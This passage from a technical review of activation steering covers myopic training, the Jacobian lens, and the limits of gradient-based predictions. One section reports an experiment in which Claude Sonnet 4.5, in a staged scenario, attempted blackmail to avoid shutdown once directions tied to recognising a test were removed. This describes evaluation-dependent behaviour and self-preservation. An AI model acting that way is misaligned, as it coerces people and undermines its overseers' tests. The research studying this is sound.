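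To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they used myopic training, as in their artificial task. This removes the off-diagonal terms from the training gradient, so training never adjusts the computation at an earlier position to reduce the loss at a later one. Later positions can still use earlier activations through attention, so a myopic model can leave breadcrumbs, but it cannot learn to pre-cache.

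They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss is the average surprisal per token, so lower is better:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that improvement. The remaining gap of 0.12 means the myopic model typically assigns the correct token about 11% less probability. It does slightly better than the ordinary model at the very start of a text and then falls behind, as one would expect if it had less prepared information to draw on.

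Another test measured how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next token because its training also rewards activations that help with later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained a model that took all its activations for earlier tokens from the finished ordinary model, so that it could be trained solely to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. The team continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and myopic training reduced performance more as model size increased. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, so the GPT-2 figure may be a poor guide to the models people use now.

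Later predictions still depend heavily on activations at earlier positions, as the loss of 5.33 shows. The results suggest that, at least in small models, the features that matter for the next token are largely the same ones that matter for later tokens. A direction found from the next token alone could therefore keep influencing the text through attention, though not necessarily in the intended way.

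### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger increase in loss from myopic training. They trained four-layer models on short children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, so the myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability as the ordinary models did.

This is surprising, because the models were tiny and Wu and colleagues had found that blocking does more harm in larger models. Part of the explanation is probably that the two teams blocked different parts of the gradient. Before attention can use an earlier activation, the model multiplies it by weights that produce "keys" and "values". Wu and colleagues let later errors train those weights and blocked only the path from there into the earlier activation. Rofin and colleagues blocked both, which also makes it harder for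 the model to learn to use attention at all. The data and the length of training differed too.

Rofin and colleagues also traced where individual features come from. For a chosen activation, they split the training gradient into three parts:

- direct: the effect of the next-token error that passes through this activation
- pre-cached: the effect of later errors that passes through this activation
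- shared: everything that bypasses this activation

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training on position 50 can make a feature that is useful there appear at position 10 as well.

They tested this on a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect the next move, because flipping the piece there would not change which moves are legal. The direct gradient did not detectably contribute to the model's representation of those squares, but the pre-cached and shared gradients did. In the story models, representations of parts of speech and grammatical roles came mainly from the direct gradient. The representation of a word's position in the whole story depended more on the pre-cached gradient in the middle layers.

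To compute a steering direction, we freeze the weights and differentiate with respect to the activation, so the shared part disappears. The other two parts correspond to the next-token term and the later terms of formula (2).

### Comparing later effects with the next-token effect

Retraining a large model to trace its gradients would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B the team removed features from the finished model. They used features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 15. For each feature, they collected texts in which it was strongly active, removed it at the token where it peaked, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over a window of ten following tokens. Their ratio for a feature with direction *w* is

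*Q*(*w*) = (sum of the KL divergences at later positions) / (KL divergence at the next token)

They calculated *Q* for 14,565 features, leaving out those with almost no effect anywhere in the window. Their examples of typical features have *Q* between 0.1 and 1.1. The next token accounts for 91% of the total change within the window when *Q* is 0.1, and 48% when it is 1.1. So a typical feature usually affects the next token about as much as all the later tokens in the window combined, or more.

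*Q* ranges from 0.002, for a feature related to scripts and stylesheets in web code, to about 13,700, for one related to class and method definitions. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure are unusually common at both ends of this range. Some of them act late, plausibly because the start of a code block constrains what can come many tokens later.

The largest values of *Q* probably exaggerate the later effects. In code, the next token is often nearly certain, so removing a feature barely changes the prediction. If the KL divergence is 0.00001 at the next token and 0.1 in total afterwards, *Q* is 10,000 even though the later effect is modest. Rofin and colleagues average the ratio over several texts, so a single text of this kind can dominate the average.

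For typical features, however, *Q* can understate how much later tokens contribute to a gradient. When changes are small, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. Suppose nine later tokens each have a ninth of the next token's divergence, so that *Q* is 1. Each later shift is then about a third as large as the shift at the next token. The nine shifts add up to three times the next-token effect if they all favour the behaviour we want, but they may cancel out if some oppose it. *Q* is 1 in both cases because KL divergence has no sign.

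Rofin and colleagues also steered with the features, adding each one at every token while the model wrote 20 tokens from scratch. High-*Q* features led to more code and punctuation than average. This supports the link between delayed effects and formal text, but the team didn't test whether high-*Q* features steer long replies better.

To test whether high-*Q* features contain the model's predictions of upcoming tokens, the team trained linear maps that use a single activation to predict a token up to five places beyond the next one. These maps relied less on high-*Q* features than on low-*Q* ones. A feature can therefore have a large effect on later tokens without specifying what they will be.

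### The Jacobian lens

A direction that includes later effects by design comes from the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find which words an activation makes the model more inclined to write, now or later. For each layer, they compute one averaged Jacobian:

(7)  *J* = average over *t*, *t*′ ≥ *t* and prompts of [ ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*) ]

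Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at position *t* in the chosen layer, and *h*_final(*t*′) is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. The prompts are 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the model's training data. For their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team used the second-to-last layer as the final one, because the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

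To compute *J*, they run the model on a passage, choose one entry of the final vector, sum that entry over all positions, and backpropagate the sum to every layer. This gives one row of each layer's matrix. They repeat this for every entry and average over positions and passages. For a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, a thousand passages would require about 4.1 million backward passes. Ten passages were enough to beat the older methods described below, and more brought only modest gains.

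A 128-token passage contains 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later position. Only 128 of these, or 1.6%, concern the next token. The two positions in a pair are 42 tokens apart on average and at most 127. By number of terms alone, the lens mostly concerns tokens beyond the next one.

Multiplying *J* by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. If *w*ᵤ is the unembedding row of token *u*, its lens vector is

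*v*ᵤ = *J*ᵀ *w*ᵤ

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains why this is a natural steering direction. Once the fixed parts of the final normalisation are merged into *w*ᵤ, the gradient of the token's logit in each context is a Jacobian multiplied by *w*ᵤ. Since *w*ᵤ is the same in every context, averaging the Jacobians and then multiplying by *w*ᵤ gives the average gradient. The lens vector is therefore the direction in which a very small push raises the logit most, on average over contexts. As with the last-layer formula, raising a logit is not quite the same as raising a probability.

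The lens can also translate an activation into words. Multiplying the activation by *J* and passing the result through the model's usual final steps gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation tends to make the model say.

### What the averaging favours

Ostrow and colleagues show that averaging over later positions works like a filter that keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. Suppose one small push changes a logit by +1, −1, +1 and −1 at four successive positions, and another push of the same size changes it by +0.3 at all four. The first push has the larger effect on the next token, but its effects average to zero, so the lens gives more weight to the second, whose average is +0.3.

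The effect of a document's overall topic might stay roughly constant from token to token, while the type of word expected next changes quickly. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight the Jacobian for each distance before averaging, to pick out effects that follow other patterns across tokens. With weights that alternate between +1 and −1, the first push in the example would count fully and the second would vanish. They tested these lenses on an artificial prediction task, so it remains open whether the lenses help with steering a language model.

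Averaging over all positions favours directions with steady effects, which seems desirable for long-run behaviour. But it makes a direction look weak if it changes only a single decision halfway through an answer, even though that change can matter.

### Steering and swapping with lens vectors

Researchers can add a lens vector to an activation like any other steering vector, but Gurnee and colleagues more often swap two concepts. Suppose the lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" have length one and are perpendicular, and an activation contains 3 units of the first and 1 of the second. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby", and the rest of the activation stays the same. Real lens vectors aren't perpendicular, so a least-squares fit determines how much of each the activation contains.

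In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every position, the researchers swapped the chosen item for another from the same category. They counted the swap as a success if the new item was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

They also made a more conventional vector for each concept by taking the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average activation over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into two parts. The part inside the lens space is the best approximation using up to 16 lens vectors with positive weights, and the part outside is the remainder. All the changes were the same size.

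| Vectors used for the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the lens space | 59% |
| Part of the concept vector outside the lens space | 5% |

Only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's squared length lies in the lens space, so most of the vector has little influence on which item the model names. Something similar may be true of other difference-of-means vectors.

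This test suits the lens particularly well, because it scores a single word and the lens vectors come from the logits of single words. A harder test used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping lens vectors gave the answer matching the new intermediate step 60% of the time. For vectors built from average activations, the part inside the lens space succeeded 61% of the time and the part outside it 28%.

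Some effects passed through attention to later positions. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added one lens vector throughout the user's message. When the model came to name the thought in its reply, it usually gave the right word, without having written it earlier.

They then switched off 1% of the attention heads in the middle layers, choosing those that carry lens vectors between positions most strongly and accurately. (A head is one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer.) The most probable next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads. Someone measuring only the next token would have concluded that these heads hardly matter, but switching them off reduced how often the model named the planted thought from 54% of trials to 9%.

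A lens vector can also affect words that come before the one it represents. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "the morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well.

Another experiment changed what the model said about a passage's language but not the language it wrote in, a less encouraging result for anyone who wants to steer a whole reply. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with various tasks and swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote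 fluent Spanish. The test covered only eight passages, and swapping at more positions might have had a larger effect.

### The best predictor of the next token

Two older lenses help show the role of the next token. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to an earlier layer, as if *J* were the identity matrix. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and adds a constant vector, both trained to match the model's final next-token prediction.

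As expected, the tuned lens predicted the next token best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an unspoken intermediate concept, such as "spider" in the question about legs. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall.

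In two of the sets, the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts. In other cases the concepts appeared, but below guesses about the model's output. Removing the Jacobian lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the answers to multi-step questions about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

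A direction can predict the next word very well but still be poor for changing the computation that leads to an answer. The comparison doesn't show that the next-token target is the only cause, because the tuned lens also learns from correlations instead of measuring the effect of a small change. If a certain topic usually leads to a certain word, the tuned lens can learn to predict the word from the topic, even where the word isn't yet present in the activation.

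### Does including later positions help?

A fairer test keeps the Jacobian and changes only which positions it covers. Gurnee and colleagues computed one version from each position's effect on itself, with attention between positions switched off, and another from its effects on strictly later positions. They also tried holding the attention patterns fixed during backpropagation. All the versions performed fairly similarly at recovering intermediate concepts and changing the model's output. However, one outside reading of the same results is that the version without later positions was only slightly better than the logit lens, and that most of the improvement came from including later positions.

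Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of effect by either removing the pairs that match a position with itself or keeping only those pairs. The vectors' ability to predict upcoming tokens and their ability to reveal concepts tended to improve or worsen together, although the researchers had expected each version to be better at one of the two. This fits the breadcrumbs explanation. If the direction that makes a model output "spider" now is close to the one that makes "spider" available for later use, then leaving out the next token won't change the vector much.

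The size of the Jacobians also varies greatly with position and layer. Yan and colleagues found that same-position effects become especially prominent in later layers, where fewer attention layers remain to carry a change to other positions. The 1.6% of terms that concern the next token can therefore have far more than 1.6% of the weight in the average.

Among the other pairs, a few positions influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones. Keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the lens considerably. Weighting every position equally seems to add noise from positions where the activation has little effect.

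Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5 the lens gives meaningful words from about 38% of the way through the model. In the middle layers, the top word often stays the same over neighbouring positions, which suggests lasting content such as a topic or a plan. In roughly the last 8% of the layers, the lens instead gives the word the model is about to write, and a vector added there mostly changes which token comes next. Most of Raj's best steering layers overlap with the start of the more useful middle layers.

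### A failed replication on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens doesn't work equally well on every model. The logit lens recovered the model's own next token better than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. Using more text made no real difference.

Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly, so its failure to do so here is less damaging than it looks. But it also did worse on tokens one to five places further ahead, where one would expect it to have an advantage. GPT-2 may be an unusually favourable model for the logit lens, and GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters. Other researchers reproduced several of the main results on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B, using just 25 passages.

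The GPT-2 experiment also showed a problem with judging a lens by its word lists. Both lenses end with the same final steps, which add a fixed amount to each token's score. This amount differs between tokens and had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so it favoured common words and punctuation whatever the activation contained. Subtracting it made both lenses look much worse, though the logit lens still did better. It has no effect on steering, because a term that doesn't depend on the activation contributes nothing to the gradient. But it makes a plausible common word at the top of a list weak evidence that a direction represents that word.

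### Why a lens vector is not the gradient of a behaviour

The Jacobian lens takes later tokens into account, but only in fixed passages of text. These passages are shorter than many replies, and the model didn't write them in answer to a user.

The lens also has no behaviour score. The lens vector for "flattery" makes the model more likely to write the word "flattery", which a flattering reply rarely contains. The Spanish passage showed a similar difference between naming something and doing it.

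Even when the behaviour is just writing a particular word, a lens vector differs from the gradient of B(*v*). Suppose the score is the number of times the token *u* appears in a reply. The expected score is the sum, over positions, of the average probability of *u* given the text so far. Steering can raise the expected score by making *u* more likely after the same text, or by changing the text that comes before.

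The lens vector approximates only the first of these effects, and only crudely. The same rise in a word's logit changes its probability far more when the word is already plausible than when it is very unlikely, so the true gradient gives much more weight to contexts where the word is plausible. The lens weights all contexts equally, including the great majority in which nobody would write that word.

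The second effect is missing altogether. Suppose the model can write "spider" at either of two positions. The probability is 0.1 at the first position. At the second, it is 0.5 if the model wrote "spider" at the first and 0.1 otherwise. A push that raises each of these probabilities by 0.02 adds 0.04 to the expected count when the earlier text is fixed. It adds another 0.008 because writing "spider" once makes a second mention more likely. This effect could be much larger for a word that introduces a new topic, over hundreds of tokens.

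The same issue makes one of Gurnee and colleagues' results hard to interpret. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Without steering, the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 71% of replies, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. The researchers then removed the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of replies mentioning a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

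They conclude that the model had been holding back because it internally recognised the test. But removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is being tested, and omitting that sentence may itself change the rest of the reply. Running the same intervention with the sentence already written into the reasoning would help show how much of the change depends on the words themselves.

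## Why a small push does not predict a large one

A prediction based on a gradient assumes that the rates of change at the starting point hold along the whole push. Steering vectors are often too long for that. Ayyub, for example, set each push to 35% of the residual stream's length. If *f* is the quantity we want to change, such as a logit difference, its value after a push is given by the Taylor expansion

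(8)  *f*(*h* + α*v*) = *f*(*h*) + α ∇*f* · *v* + ½ α² *v*ᵀ*Hv* + …

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the dots stand for terms in α³ and higher powers. A gradient-based prediction keeps only the first two terms. Halving α halves the gradient term and quarters the Hessian term, so the omitted terms stop mattering if the push is short enough. How short that is depends on the omitted terms themselves, so we can't find out from the gradient.

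Suppose a push of length *a* in direction *x* raises a behaviour by tanh(*a*), a curve that starts steeply and levels off at 1. A push of the same length in direction *y* raises it by 0.1*a* + 0.2*a*². At *a* = 0, the slope is 1 for *x* and 0.1 for *y*.

| Length of push | Predicted along *x* | Actual along *x* | Predicted along *y* | Actual along *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
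| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The gradient is ten times larger along *x* than along *y*, and very short pushes along *x* do have about ten times the effect. The effects are equal at a length just below 2, and at length 5 the push along *y* has more than five times the effect of the push along *x*.

Adding the Hessian term makes the prediction for *y* exact but doesn't change the prediction for *x*, because tanh has no curvature at zero. Adding the third-order term makes the prediction for *x* much worse, giving about −37 at length 5. A Taylor expansion uses only the derivatives at the starting point, and tanh levels off farther away.

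If the two effects add up, the gradient at the start is (1, 0.1), and a push of length 5 in that direction achieves 1.1. The best push of that length, about (1.0, 4.9), achieves 6.05. An optimiser can find this better push if it keeps recomputing the gradient at the full push length, as MELBO does. At the end of the first push, the slope along *x* has almost vanished and the slope along *y* has risen to 0.3, so its next steps turn towards *y*.

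### Where the curvature comes from

If a transformer consisted only of matrix multiplications, formula (8) would be exact after two terms. The softmax in attention, the normalisation steps, and the activation functions in the feed-forward layers break this linearity. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the nonlinear factors in these parts at the values they take for one input. The whole model then reduces to a linear map from input embeddings to output vector, which reproduces the true output with a relative error of about one in a million. But the map is accurate only for that input, because a different input would change the frozen factors. So even an almost perfect linear description of one computation doesn't predict what happens after a push.

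Softmax in attention produces a threshold. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, and softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one and determine how much the head reads from each position. Suppose a position has a weight of 0.001. Raising its score by 1 lifts the weight only to 0.0027. Raising the score by 7 lifts it to 0.52, whereas extrapolating from the initial slope gives only 0.008. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight *w* becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/*w*), which is 6.9 here. A weight already close to 1 can hardly rise, and it barely falls until its score has dropped a long way.

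The attention scores themselves can also change nonlinearly with α. Each score is the dot product of a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Adding the steering vector at every position changes both, so the product gains an α² term that the gradient leaves out. Gated feed-forward layers also multiply two quantities that depend on the activation, so they can produce the same kind of accelerating growth as direction *y*.

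Normalisation makes the effect of a push level off as the push grows. Adding a push of length *a* at right angles to an activation of length 10, then rescaling the result to length 1, gives a component of *a*/√(100 + *a*²) along the push. This is 0.10 for a push of 1, 0.71 for a push of 10 and 0.98 for a push of 50, whereas extrapolating from the slope at zero would give 0.1, 1 and 5. The original content shrinks from 1 to 0.995, 0.71 and 0.20. A very long push therefore gains little extra influence but greatly shrinks everything else in the activation, which is one plausible reason why strong steering produces gibberish.

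In some regions, activations also seem able to move with little effect on the output. The experiments in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually shifted the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed for most of the way, then changed sharply at a boundary. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size.

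Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, mapped these plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction, kept its length fixed, and recorded how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. Difference-of-means directions for concepts such as wealth or gender left the plateau sooner than mixtures of two such directions. The difference is modest. The curve they fitted to wealth and gender implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 6% further to leave the plateau.

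On a plateau, the gradient is small in every direction and doesn't measure the distance to the edge, so a direction with a slightly smaller gradient might reach the edge first. The experiments measured movement in activations and next-token predictions, so a model that has left a plateau may not have changed its behaviour in any useful way.

### Comparing the prediction with the real change

Researchers who study which parts of a model produce an output have compared gradient predictions with real changes many thousands of times. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates the same change without making the replacement. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations, which is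 the token-swap estimate of formula (6) applied inside the model.

Gradient-based estimates can agree poorly with measured effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. When the researchers moved the activation gradually in one badly overestimated case, the effect rose steeply at first and then flattened, as along direction *x*.

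The gradient also often underestimates the effect of a large change. *AtP* (2024) describes many important queries and keys that the gradient ranked far too low because the attention softmax was saturated. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, recovered a large share of them.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in gradient-based patching estimates to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were practically uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than the uncorrected estimate. So in steering, we can't judge how large a push the gradient can predict by looking only at the layer where we add the vector.

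One warning sign of a poor estimate is a large Hessian term in formula (8) relative to the gradient term. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Computing the ratio takes about three times as long as a backward pass.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that such errors often don't average out over many prompts. If the gradient overestimates a component's effect on one prompt, it tends to overestimate it on others from the same task. When they measured the true effects on a few prompts and used the typical error to correct the averages on new ones, the error for factual questions fell by 75% to 79%. Averaging gradients over a thousand passages, as the Jacobian lens does, can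 therefore estimate the average slope very precisely without better predicting the effect of a large push.

Patching tests may overstate how well the gradient predicts the effect of a large push. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of swapping whole activations, so ordinary differences between prompts rarely pushed attention past its threshold. A direction found by optimisation can reach that threshold, and a strong steering vector might too.

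### Averaging gradients along the path

The standard repair is to compute the gradient at several points between the start and the end of the push, and average them. This method, integrated gradients, rests on an exact identity:

(9)  *f*(*h* + α*v*) − *f*(*h*) = α*v* · (average of ∇*f* over all points from *h* to *h* + α*v*)

In the example, we can split the push of length 5 into five equal pieces and take the gradient in the middle of each. The estimate for *x* is then 0.998 (the true value is 1.000), and the estimate for *y* is exactly 5.5.

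Averaging gradients along the path also helps when the gradient at the start is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the example of the KL divergence between patched and unpatched predictions. Like MELBO's objective, this divergence is at its minimum before any change, so the starting gradient alone assigns every component an effect of zero. Averaging includes gradients from further along the path, which are not zero.

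Zhang and Wang tested how much this helps. In one task the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, and the contrasting prompt swaps the names. In another it has to complete a fact, and the contrasting prompt replaces one token with a random one. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Second-order" estimates include the Hessian term, either once for the whole push or separately for each fifth of it.

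| Model and task | One gradient | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Average of ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

Using ten gradients removes most of the error on GPT-2 and Qwen. On Pythia with names, the push is so long that a single second-order step overshoots and doubles the error, as adding another term did for tanh. Nothing helps much on the factual questions.

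The last result is odd because formula (9) is exact for any smooth function if we average over enough points. The effect might change abruptly between the ten points, or part of the error might be unrelated to the curve along the path. Five second-order steps give almost the same figures, so the remaining error isn't specific to one way of averaging.

Computing time is another limit. Using a separate path for every attention head takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Blending the two inputs takes less computation than blending activations because it needs only one interpolation for the whole model instead of one per layer (*MIB*, 2025). *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path guided by the gradients, to keep more of it out of flat regions.

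A more basic limitation of integrated gradients for steering is that we have to choose a push before we can average the gradient along it. In the example, the average gradient along the path from zero to (5, 0) is (0.2, 0.1), which correctly gives the push's effect as 5 × 0.2 = 1. But the path never moves along *y*, so the average includes the slope along *y* only at *y* = 0 and does not show that a long push along *y* would do far better.

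### Removing the directions of highest curvature

Azizi and colleagues argue that, as well as causing prediction error, curvature identifies the harmful part of a steering vector. For ordinary difference-of-means vectors, they analysed the Hessian of −log *p*(target) with respect to the vector, averaged over 12 prompts. The target is a first token that signals the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The full matrix would have up to 17 million entries, so they estimated only its extreme eigenvectors, using differences between gradients at nearby vectors.

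The 15 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, in absolute size, are the "sharp" directions. A formula in the paper shows what they have in common. The main part of the Hessian is an average of

*J*ᵀ*CJ*

where *J* is the Jacobian from the steered activation to the logits, and *C* is the covariance matrix of the next-token probabilities. With only two possible tokens, *C* reduces to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.01 when one token has probability 0.99. Sharp directions are therefore mostly those that strongly shift the balance between plausible next tokens.

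Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours, at three layers each (36 conditions). They kept only the sharp part of each steering vector, rescaled it to full length, and checked whether the intended first token or its opposite was more probable. The opposite token was more probable on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

The failure rates for sharp directions are weaker evidence than they seem. The measure compares the two tokens only after steering, so a vector that did nothing would still fail on every input where the unsteered model already preferred the wrong token. Vectors built from random directions failed on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, which is higher than some of the rates for sharp directions. In other conditions, sharp directions were clearly worse than random ones. For sycophancy on Llama 3.1 8B, for example,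 they failed on at least 99% of inputs at all three layers.

Vectors built from the 15 directions with the lowest curvature usually did better than random ones, but for sycophancy they still failed on 25% to 59% of inputs, even at the best layer for each model.

The results on generated text are stronger. The researchers subtracted the sharp part from the original vector. This part makes up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector points in almost the same direction as the original. They generated 50 replies of 80 to 150 tokens per condition with greedy decoding and scored them with automatic classifiers. The cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 conditions, which covered three of the behaviours. One of the largest gains was for sentiment on Mistral 7B, where the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

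The gains were much smaller for sycophancy. In a repeat with 200 replies per condition, scores improved by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original vectors had made the models less honest than they were without steering, and removing the sharp part mostly just reduced that harm.

A small component of a steering vector can matter more over a long text than at the first token. On Llama, removing the sharp part of the vector barely changed the first-token results, but over the course of the text it cut the KL divergence from the unsteered predictions to between a quarter and a third of its original value. On Mistral, the divergence grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens with the original vector and 2.5-fold with the sharp part removed.

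The cleaned vector might work better only because it disturbs the model less. On Llama, the original vector's divergence was about 19. At that divergence, a token that the steered model is nearly certain of would have a probability of around one in 180 million without steering. Reducing the original vector's strength would also lower the divergence, so comparing the two vectors at equal divergence would show whether the original works worse because of its direction or only because of its strength.

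Relying on a single first token is probably not the main weakness. For sycophancy in Llama, the researchers replaced that token with groups of six to eight tokens for and against the behaviour. The sharp directions overlapped only partly with the earlier ones, but the cleaned vectors had similar honesty scores, 0.83 and 0.85.

### Sensitive directions that help and sensitive directions that hurt

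These results seem to contradict the success of MELBO and Power Steering, which look for the directions a model responds to most. Power Steering ranks directions by *J*ᵀ*J*, and the main part of Azizi and colleagues' Hessian is an average of *J*ᵀ*CJ*. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found that MELBO directions leave the plateau sooner than mixtures of them do. The same is true of directions for recognisable concepts, but not of random directions.

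However, the two lines of work measure sensitivity at different points in the model. Power Steering's Jacobian ends at a later layer's activations, which in the arithmetic experiment is several layers before the output. The Jacobian used by Azizi and colleagues ends at the logits for the first token, so their sharp directions may have a larger component that affects only the next word.

The number of prompts also differs. Power Steering usually takes its directions from one prompt and works best on similar prompts, while Azizi and colleagues average over 12 prompts and test on 100 others. Because this kind of curvature has no sign, a direction that flips a decision one way on some prompts and the other way on others would still have a high average curvature.

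The choice of vector and sign probably matters most. Ayyub and Strand generated many candidates and kept the vector and sign that produced the behaviour they wanted. Azizi and colleagues used all 15 directions together, with signs and proportions set by the small part of the difference-of-means vector that happened to lie along them.

The findings are compatible because high sensitivity means that a small push has a large effect, not that the effect is the intended one. Sensitive directions are useful to someone who will test each candidate and discard most of them, but they are a problem in a vector that contains some of them by accident.

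### When first-order predictions hold up

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports the most favourable evidence for gradients, from steering experiments on 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. The experiments added the Jacobian-lens vector for one word about halfway up the model and measured how the log-probabilities of other words changed. Pushing a model towards "dog", for instance, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The first-order prediction for each other word is the dot product of its lens vector with the added vector.

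Across 300 steered words and 1,500 candidates, the predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70. Shuffling the words reduced the correlation to between 0.01 and 0.04. The pushes were large, each as long as a typical activation at that layer. In 18 of the 19 models, for at least 92% of words, the push made the steered word the most probable next token.

A rank correlation compares the order of the changes, not their size. Suppose the gradient predicts changes of 5, 2 and 1, and the true changes are 1.00, 0.96 and 0.76, as they would be if every effect levelled off like tanh. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the largest prediction is five times too big. The test also subtracts the average change for each steered word and for each candidate, so it measures which words gain relative to others, not whether probabilities rise overall.

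Gradients can thus rank effects well at full steering strength if all the effects change with strength in roughly the same way. The ranking fails when some level off while others accelerate, as in the opening example. Effects on related words in the same model might well follow similar curves, because they pass through the same normalisation and softmax. It is less clear whether effects on entire behaviours do, since this experiment measured single words on fixed 128-token passages, not text that the steered model had written.

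### What strong steering does to summaries

How a behaviour responds to increasing strength in generated text is easiest to see where researchers vary the strength in steps. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, did so for summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers, using difference-of-means vectors in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. These are their averages for news summaries by Llama 3 1B, where a lower complexity score means simpler language:

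| Steering strength | Focus on the chosen topic | Sentiment | Complexity of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 6.69 |
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 6.52 |
| 0 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 5.40 |

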